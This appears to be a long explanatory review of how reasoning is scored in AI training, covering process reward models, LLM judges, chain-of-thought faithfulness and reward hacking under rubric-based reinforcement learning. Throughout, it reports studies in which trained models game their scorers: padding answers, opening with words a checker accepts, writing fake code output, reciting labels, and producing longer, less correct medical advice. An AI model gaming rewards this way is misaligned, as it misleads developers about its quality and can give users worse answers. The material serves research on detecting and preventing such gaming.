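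A process reward model looks better suited to judging reasoning, since it scores each step. Its usefulness depends on how people labelled the steps in its training examples. If they only marked each sentence as true or false, all four sentences in the list about the spoon get full marks. To score the connected answer higher, the model must have learned to judge whether each step follows from the ones before it. The labels may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked steps from mathematics solutions, are mistaken.

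Scoring each sentence separately helps locate false statements. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained several reward models on answers to everyday questions from a Chinese search engine, paired with supporting documents. One learned to score the whole answer, and another to predict whether each sentence was correct. A third, which they call thinking-supervised, first judged whether a sentence matched the documents, then reasoned about what that implied, and finally decided whether the sentence was true. In their example, a document says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and an answer says that Orwell wrote it in 1949. The answer sticks to its source but is wrong, because he wrote the novel in 1948.

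Ma and colleagues measured how well each model found the incorrect sentences, using a score that is 1 if the model flags all of them and nothing else. The whole-answer model scored 0.26, the sentence model 0.32 and the thinking-supervised model 0.34. The whole-answer model was at a disadvantage because it had only one score to apply to every sentence in an answer. All three results are low. About 13 per cent of the answers in the data were incorrect, and if a similar share of sentences were incorrect, flagging every sentence would have scored 0.23.

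An LLM judge can read the whole answer and apply a link criterion, as a human marker would, but error rates vary widely between judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. In another, a reward model for mathematics accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

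To use Lean on the spoons, someone would first have to write the explanation as mathematics. Take the contact formula, with *S* for the skin's temperature, *O* for the temperature of both spoons and *e* for each contact coefficient. The claim is that if *O* is below *S* and *e*(metal) is above *e*(wood), then

*S* + (*O* − *S*) × *e*(metal) ÷ [*e*(metal) + *e*(skin)] < *S* + (*O* − *S*) × *e*(wood) ÷ [*e*(wood) + *e*(skin)]

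This means the skin ends up cooler on the metal. A proof has to show that the fraction grows with the object's coefficient and that multiplying by the negative number *O* − *S* reverses the inequality. The list of facts supplies some of the assumptions but neither step, so Lean would reject it as a proof.

Even a proof that Lean accepts shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. If somebody mistakenly assumed both that the spoons are cooler than the skin and that they are warmer, Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, because the two assumptions contradict each other. An audit of five benchmarks found many defective statements, including some with assumptions that could not all be true. The proof would also have to assume the last step in the spoon explanation,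 from cooler skin to a feeling of cold, because that step is a fact about people.

### When a right answer is a false positive

A scorer's error rate depends on what its designer wants it to reward. The answer checker gave credit to both spoon answers, which is correct if the target is the right final answer. If the target is a valid explanation, crediting the list was a false positive. Gupta and Joshi make this point about any right answer reached through flawed steps.

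In one real case, a logic benchmark required models to work out the general rule behind some examples, but its checker tested only whether the model had labelled the examples correctly. Models trained with an outcome reward learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks. Those answers count as recitation only if the designer wanted rules rather than just correct labels.

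A model can reach a right answer in several ways without the reasoning that a question is meant to test. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. Memorisation is their term for reproducing a text almost word for word. They use "comprehension" in a sense weaker than understanding, to cover answers that a model can reach by association. For example, one benchmark question says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were and asks where he might go. The word "people" is enough to suggest the answer "populated areas". They reserve "reasoning" for a search in which each intermediate result determines what to try next and when to stop.

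What a question tests depends on what the model has already seen, as it does with pupils. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. On the next problem, the first model may have to search for a solution while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern, but an answer checker would give both full marks for a correct answer.

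Adding a judge that reads the reasoning reduces these false positives without removing them. Take 100 right answers, of which 30 have flawed reasoning. Suppose that the judge catches 60 per cent of the flawed answers and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones:

| | Flawed reasoning | Sound reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Rejected by the judge | 18 | 7 | 25 |
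| Rewarded | 12 | 63 | 75 |

With the answer checker alone, 30 per cent of the rewarded answers are flawed. Adding the judge lowers this to 16 per cent (12 of 75), but seven sound answers then go unrewarded.

The share of rewarded answers that are flawed depends heavily on the writer. If 60 of the 100 right answers had flawed reasoning, the same judge would reward 24 flawed answers and 36 sound ones, so 40 per cent of the rewarded answers would be flawed. A judge may also catch fewer mistakes as the writer improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without an answer key rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. If the judge in the table caught only 17 per cent of the flawed answers, about 28 per cent of the rewarded answers would be flawed at the table's original proportion of flawed answers, which is hardly better than with no judge.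 A developer who tests a judge on answers from an older model may therefore overestimate how well it will mark answers from a stronger one.

### Right verdicts for poor reasons

When an LLM judge writes out its reasons, people can check them, but developers usually train and test such judges on their verdicts alone. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons as well.

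Wang and colleagues began with a dataset in which experts had compared two responses to a prompt and explained their choice. A language model divided each explanation into separate reasons, and they kept the examples with three to seven reasons. The judge then received the two responses, listed its five most important reasons and gave a verdict. Another model matched the judge's reasons to the experts'. Each reason could match only one other, so a judge couldn't get credit several times for one vague remark. They measured the average share of the experts' reasons that a judge recovered, which they call "rationale consistency".

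In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B, mainly because response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Both o3 and o3-mini chose B. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them. It cited B's emoji, clear labels and "Under 100 Characters" heading, but did not check whether the advertisements kept to the limit.

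Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider test of 19 models. o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower than o3's. The best models recovered only about 40 per cent of the experts' reasons.

That figure needs some care because a judge limited to five reasons can't match all seven of an expert's, and a judge that notices a real fault the expert missed gets no credit for it. The score would be easier to interpret if we also knew what share of one expert's reasons another expert would give. The gap between the two models is still informative, since both had the same limit and were compared with the same experts. The paper also describes right verdicts for wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment", a term that usually implies a model is hiding its aims, but nothing in o3-mini's praise of emoji suggests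 that it was hiding anything.

The researchers then trained judges to give better reasons. They used generative reward models, which are language models that write reasons before their verdict and serve as the reward model for another system. The reward for each judgement was

reward = rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score is 1 if the verdict matches the experts' and 0 if it doesn't. The rationale score depends on how many of the experts' reasons the judge gives and how early it gives them. Suppose experts preferred the connected spoon answer for two reasons: it mentions the heat leaving the hand, and it explains why faster cooling feels colder. A judge that lists only these two reasons scores 1. If it begins with "the writing is clearer" and then gives the same two reasons, one of its first two reasons matches and two of its first three do, so it scores (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or 0.58.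 If it then chooses the list of facts as the better answer, its reward is zero.

This formula penalises irrelevant reasons only when they come before relevant ones, so a judge can add any number of them at the end of its list without lowering its score. Wang and colleagues limited the length of the list when they tested the judges' reasons, but not during training.

They compared this training with training on verdicts alone, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can choose the better of two responses when the difference is subtle or the style is misleading. JudgeBench tests judgements about hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both benchmarks score only the verdict, in per cent:

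| Model | Reward during training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons × verdict | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons × verdict | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Rewarding better reasons therefore produced better verdicts, but the gains were uneven. On JudgeBench, the larger model's score rose from 76.2 to 95.2 per cent on code and from 65.6 to 73.4 per cent on knowledge, but stayed at 82.1 per cent on mathematics.

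Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the judge's reasons. Because the reward no longer depended on the verdict, the judge began to contradict its reasons and could correctly explain why one response was better but choose the other. Multiplying the scores for the reasons and the verdict prevents this, because the judge gets no reward unless both are at least partly right.

Training judges on verdicts alone made their reasons worse. On the main test, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas training with the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent with verdict-only training, but fell to almost zero with the combined reward. The two kinds of judge earned nearly identical scores for their verdicts during training, so a developer who watched only those scores would not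 have seen the difference.

The improvement was much smaller on creative writing, which was not the judges' main training material. Rationale consistency rose from 0.239 to 0.253 with the combined reward and fell to 0.168 with verdicts alone, so in unfamiliar subjects the method mostly prevented a decline. The method also needs experts to explain their choices, and Wang and colleagues doubt that language models can yet supply those explanations instead.

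Finally, the researchers used the judges to train another model. The model trained with the better judge scored 69.1 per cent on a test of creative writing, against 62.0 per cent with the verdict-only judge. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Length, confidence and number of facts

o3-mini's praise for emoji is an example of a judge responding to the surface of an answer. Training on verdicts made this more common in the Qwen3 judges too. The proportion of their reasons that concerned only format, length or tone rose substantially, then returned to nearly its original level under the combined reward.

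Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which judges approved responses with no content, consisting only of a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B approved such responses 80.6 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and o1 6.0 per cent. These are old models, so the rates may not hold for current ones. A preference for long answers can't explain why a judge would approve a colon. Judges can evidently respond to signs of reasoning even when the response contains none.

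Process reward models can also reward wording. In one study in the survey, a policy trained against such a model earned steadily higher scores, but 43 per cent of the gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses. If the rephrasing kept the logic intact, that part of the gain came from the wording.

Gupta and Joshi also cite an estimate that nine leading judges make so many of the same mistakes that together they provide about as much evidence as two independent judges.

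None of these experiments separates the effects of length, confidence and the number of facts, which often increase together in model-written answers. A developer could test them one at a time with the spoon answers. To test for fact-counting, they could add "metal is shiny" and "wood contains air" to the list and see whether its score goes up. To test for length, they could double the length of the connected explanation without adding a step. To test for confidence, they could begin one copy of that explanation with "I think" and another with "There is no doubt that". The explanation is equally good in each version, so any consistent difference in score is a bias.

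A harder test would have the judge compare a short explanation, such as "Your hand cools faster on metal, and you feel your hand's temperature," with a long, confident list of ten true facts, so that the judge's biases favor the list. If it scores the list higher, it is unsuitable for marking explanations, however well its choices agree with people's on ordinary pairs. In ordinary pairs, the better answer is often longer and more polished, so a judge can agree with people by rewarding length and polish.

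### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A scorer that reads the reasoning can judge only what the model wrote. Many models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This working may not have produced the answer, because the answer could already have been fixed before the model wrote the first step.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, devised two measures to test this. The causal importance of reasoning, or CIR, measures how much the answer depends on the chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off after its first word-piece, then after two, and so on, and make the model answer immediately each time. Let *p*ₖ be the probability it gives to its original answer after *k* of the *T* pieces, and let *p*ₜ be the probability after the whole chain. Then

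CIR = the average over all *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives "the metal one" a probability of 0.95 after the full chain. If it gave 0.95 throughout, CIR is 0. If it gave 0.10 for the first half of the chain and 0.95 from then on, each comparison is 0.62 in the first half (with logarithms to base 2) and 0 in the second, so CIR is 0.31.

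Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another reader could get the answer from the chain. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain, then ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once from the question and chain together and once from the chain alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. Yu and colleagues stress that this test is lenient because a chain may pass without containing every necessary step, though one that fails is almost certainly too vague to check.

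They trained small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on 40 types of puzzle, from geometry to small sudokus, and rewarded only the final answer. For the 3-billion-parameter model, CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzle types and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

One explanation is that the models didn't need the reasoning. To check this, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. On the puzzle types where CIR and SR had both ended low, these models did slightly better than the ones that wrote out their reasoning, by about 5 percentage points on average. Where either measure had ended high, the models that wrote out their reasoning did better by 18 points. So the written reasoning was useful on some puzzles and unnecessary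 on others, and the reward did not distinguish between the two.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight puzzle types where both measures had been close to zero, they first trained the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then on outcomes as before. With 64 worked examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward for the right answer, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could artificially raise its SR by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers tested a stricter version of SR that removes such copies, and the improvement remained.

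These were small models solving puzzles, and larger models on harder problems may depend more on what they write. Low CIR also isn't evidence of poor understanding. A physicist knows at once that the metal spoon will feel colder and can explain why, even though they didn't use the explanation to reach the answer. But low CIR is a problem for anyone who wants to reward the process that led to an answer, because the scorer is then marking an account written afterwards. The same doubt applies to the reasons LLM judges give. Wang and colleagues trained a judge to give the experts' reasons, but matching the experts doesn't prove that those reasons determined its verdict.

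Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from valid reasoning, which are easily confused. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and valid if the steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. If a model relies on the idea that metal is a cold material, and writes this down, its reasoning is faithful but invalid. If it instead guesses "metal" and then reproduces the textbook's explanation, its reasoning is valid but unfaithful.

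They suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should affect the conclusion. In the connected spoon answer, a researcher could change "the hand is warmer than either spoon" to "the hand is cooler than either spoon" and let the model continue. If the model relies on that step, it should conclude that the metal feels warmer. If it still concludes that the metal feels colder, it probably didn't rely on the step.

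Sceptics object that written reasoning is poor evidence because models often fail tests of its faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues reply that faithfulness is something to measure and improve, and that some tests are too strict because they require a model to mention everything that influenced it. They also argue that written reasoning is often the best evidence available, since outsiders usually cannot access the inner workings of leading models.

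They prefer to check validity mechanically, for example by recalculating the arithmetic, checking a proof or repeating an agent's recorded actions. They regard marking with a rubric as a fallback that gives weaker evidence. This ranking makes sense for mathematics, but it doesn't solve the problem of the recited list. Every fact in the list is correct, and none contradicts the others or the conclusion that metal feels colder, so the list would count as valid under a literal reading of their definition. A check for understanding must also test whether the conclusion follows from the steps, and in prose that usually requires a judge.

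### Judging research without an answer key

Judges are hardest to check when there is no right answer to compare their judgments with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from poor ones. Such proposals are often plausible throughout, and a reader has to work out whether the planned experiment would answer its question.

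Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Afterwards, they agreed 68 per cent of the time on judgements they said they were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate human agreement on these at 77 per cent.

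The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of the pairs. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Even Fable 5's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the test can't reliably rank the models.

The human figure is also an estimate. No single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in every pair, so Baig and colleagues randomly drew one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. When they used only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

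The comparison also favours the researchers, because they talked the proposals over before settling on labels, whereas each model worked alone. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have conferred. A reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Since researchers who hadn't conferred barely agreed with one another, a model's disagreement with the final labels doesn't show that it judges worse than a typical researcher working alone.

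Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When two proposals addressed the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. This may help explain the models' errors, because a proposal can answer its question fully and still describe an experiment from which nobody would learn anything.

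Agreement with experts is only a stand-in for quality, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with a similar limitation. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference, labelled using the reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers were judging the submitted papers, so their scores may reflect details missing from the reconstructed proposals.

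Models have done much better where researchers can measure results directly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and a separate coding agent carry them out. It scored the models by how much computing they needed to match the best human expert on each problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Models in this test receive the result of each experiment before designing the next, so they can recover from a poor choice, whereas *TASTE* requires them to identify a poor choice from the proposal alone.

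## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in marking, where overrating a recited answer misjudges only one pupil. During training, a model writes thousands of answers and can learn to write more of the kinds that the judge overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality that the developer wanted stays the same or falls.

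### From verdicts to a reward

For questions without an answer key, such as requests for medical advice, developers often write a rubric for each question. The judge decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. Let *g* be 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be its weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts in a normalised weighted sum:

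reward = [sum of *w* × *g* over desirable criteria + sum of |*w*| × (1 − *g*) over faults] ÷ sum of all |*w*|

The reward lies between 0 and 1. Every weight in the six-point spoon rubric is 1, so the recited list and the linked answer both earn 4/6, the same score a human marker who applies no cap would give them. If the developer adds a seventh criterion, "claims that metal is naturally cold", with a weight of −2, both answers earn 6/8 because neither makes that claim. But an answer that meets all six original criteria and also makes the false claim earns 6/8 too, because its two extra points offset the penalty.

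The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, without seeing the rubric. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### Why the facts come first

Let *p*₁ to *p*₆ be the chances that the policy's answer meets each of the six spoon criteria. Then

expected reward = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₆) ÷ 6

Raising any of these chances by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the expected reward, so the policy gains most from whichever is easiest to raise. Suppose it initially includes each fact in half of its answers and each link in one answer out of 20. In 99 per cent of groups of eight, some answers include a given fact and others omit it, so the training procedure can compare them. A given link appears in only 34 per cent of groups, so the policy learns the facts first.

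Once every answer contains all four facts, only the links can raise the reward further, and with six criteria the policy might eventually learn them. Real rubrics are longer. Those that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed have about 26 criteria per question, and the policy is not shown them. An extra true sentence might match a criterion and, unless the rubric penalises padding, does not lower the score. Mentioning that wood contains air and that skin is at about 32 °C therefore raises the expected reward. The answers become long and complete, but only the few points for links reward connecting one sentence with the next.

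*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

A model can learn to pad its answers even when the checker makes no mistakes. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to find the smallest sufficient set of features, and the reward put more weight on including enough features than on leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the reward rose by 0.012 while the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58 to 33 per cent. The researchers then changed the reward to penalize each unnecessary feature.

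### When the judge credits what the answer lacks

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other used a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

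Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
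| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical verdicts, but two-thirds of its later credits were wrong. A developer would hardly expect this from the agreement rate alone, because new credits come from whatever the policy has just learned to do, including whatever misleads the judge, rather than from a random sample of verdicts. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced a similar rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

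The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions with physicians' rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept its gains to the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge treated something as stated when it wasn't, and in 29 per cent it accepted an answer that gave a related idea or was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, and the three causes had nearly the same shares.

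Link criteria are vulnerable to all of these mistakes. If the criterion is "metal conducts heat better, so the skin cools faster on it", a judge might give the point for "metal conducts heat better" alone, or fill in the part about the skin cooling from its own knowledge, as a human expert may do when reading the list. It might also accept any sentence about metal and cold. A careless judge can therefore turn a rubric with two link criteria into one with six fact criteria.

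The panel's members agreed with human experts at about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, roughly as well as human raters agree with one another, and each setting had only one training run. These weaknesses could shift the percentages, but they would not easily explain why the share of rejected credits rose under one judge and stayed level under the other.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

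A policy can also earn a high reward by actually meeting the rubric's criteria without giving a good answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged the answers as a whole, without the rubric.

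On seven-point scales, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had become 2.8 times as long.

When judging without a rubric, the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which may have enlarged the untrained model's lead. But medical answers with more false claims are worse by almost any standard.

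Mahmoud and colleagues link the reversal to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria. Those that check whether an answer contains something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that check its truth or forbid something carried 8.6 per cent. Over training, the share of the first group that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the second group that it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The researchers present this as a correlation and did not test whether reweighting the criteria would help.

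Adding more link criteria would not correct this imbalance, because a link criterion is also met by something the answer contains. These criteria would reward the policy for explaining why the metal spoon feels colder, but would not stop it from burying the explanation among 20 other sentences.

### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the addition. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

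The researchers then kept the criteria word for word and changed how the reward combined them:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
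| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a single requirement. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

In the spoon example, one group could contain the link from conduction to cooling skin and the two facts it depends on, that metal conducts heat well and that heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones. The link from cooling skin to the feeling of cold could be a second group, and the facts about wood and room temperature could be a third. The recited list then gets 2/6 and the linked answer 4/6, the same marks they get under the human marker's cap.

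Grouping also changes how much reward the policy gains by improving on each criterion. Suppose the policy states each fact in the first group 90 per cent of the time and the link 5 per cent of the time, independently. Under the sum, raising any of these rates by one percentage point adds 0.17 points to the expected reward, out of 100. Under grouping, the same increase adds 0.41 points for the link but only 0.02 for a fact.

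Grouping the criteria carelessly would remove this advantage. If the first group also required the fact about wood, and the second link also required the fact about room temperature, both answers would score zero and the policy would learn nothing from comparing them. The researchers had a similar problem when they put all the criteria into one group. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer received the same reward.

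In the table, one overall score for the same checklist worked about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so the groups may not be essential. Both methods avoid rewarding any criterion on its own. ProRubric recovers less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness, so aggregation doesn't explain the whole loss, and the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may account for some of the rest. ProRubric also still adds up its groups, and its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

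The effect also depends on the subject. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it in writing. ProRubric did slightly worse than the sum on a research test where breadth is the aim. Before training, ProRubric needs one extra pass by a language model to group each rubric. The researchers did not measure how much computation the judge used during training.

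### Changing which criteria count

A fix that takes less work is to leave the rubric as it is and ignore a random part of it during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops about 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer in a group, so the rewards stay comparable. If a policy opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised", the trick now raises its reward only at steps that keep that criterion.

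Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of three sizes. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, checked progress on separate benchmarks. Dropout needs no extra judge calls. Late in training, it raised the scores Claude gave by up to 3 points on difficult health questions and 7 on research questions, but the best scores during training were about the same with or without it.

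The policies still deteriorated with dropout. On the research questions, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. This is expected because random dropping leaves the average incentive unchanged, so over many steps the list and the linked answer about the spoon would still earn the same average score.

Rubrics often include near-duplicate criteria, so a model can still be rewarded for a trick after one of them is removed. If three criteria test for the same thing and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

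### Rewriting the criteria

Dropout can't correct a judge that gives credit for missing content. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how often this happens, using 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete whatever a criterion required and leave the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0 per cent of the credits it had given to the full answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8 per cent. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but probably not enough to explain figures this high.

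In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. If a judge generously gave the recited list 0.8 for satisfying a link criterion but 0 for containing the link, the list would score 0 on that criterion.

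After each stage of training, MetaRubric also uses the policy's answers to find loosely worded criteria. For example, the criterion "considers the patient's location" gives credit to an answer that only mentions regional differences, so a revision might require the answer to ask where the patient lives. A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on other cases and keeps the original meaning. The system also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

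Compared with training on a fixed rubric, MetaRubric improved accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research abstracts, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on difficult health questions. These gains come from the whole method, so we can't tell from them how much the rewriting contributed. The method also requires more judging, reference judgements and an altered copy of each prompt.

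In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the rubric before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer designed to earn full marks under the rubric, and another model confirms that the answer is bad. A third revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error the original rubric didn't check for. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds per question and stops after three rounds without an accepted change.

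The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 for the best rival method and 70.1 for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Repairing the rubrics takes several extra model calls per round for every question, but it is done only once.

An attack on the rubric succeeds only if the bad answer earns full marks. Such an attack could expose the missing check for "metal is naturally cold", since an answer can make that claim and still meet all six spoon criteria. An attack using the recited list would fail because the list earns only 4/6. RubricArmor therefore fills gaps in a rubric but may leave the facts worth twice as much as the links.

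### Errors that the training record cannot reveal

The harm a judge's errors do depends on their pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with checkers designed to make mistakes. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word, and its accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

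A judge that gave credit for a link whenever the text contained "therefore" would make this kind of error. The developer would see the reward go up and might conclude that the explanations were improving.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that more careful record-keeping would not, in general, expose the problem. Suppose a checker accepts 100 answers about the spoon. All 100 might be sound explanations, or half might be recitations. The policy receives the same rewards in both cases, so it changes in the same way. The log also contains the same prompts, answers, rewards and parameters, so an alarm that relies on it must go off equally often in both cases.

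The same reasoning applies to single answers. Any accepted answer could be right or wrong given the same log, so no monitor can guarantee the correct label. A correction based only on the log also cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing right answers. The log would fit equally well if the right and wrong answers were swapped, and the same correction would then replace right answers instead of wrong ones.

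These proofs rule out guarantees but not useful hints, because they allow any division into right and wrong that fits the checker's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues found one such hint by having the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of at least 0.91. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's score peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

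Outside audits add information that the log lacks, because someone who knows the truth checks some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use the results to push the policy away from accepted errors without changing the growth in total acceptance. Since every accepted answer is either right or wrong, any probability removed from the accepted errors must go to correct accepted answers.

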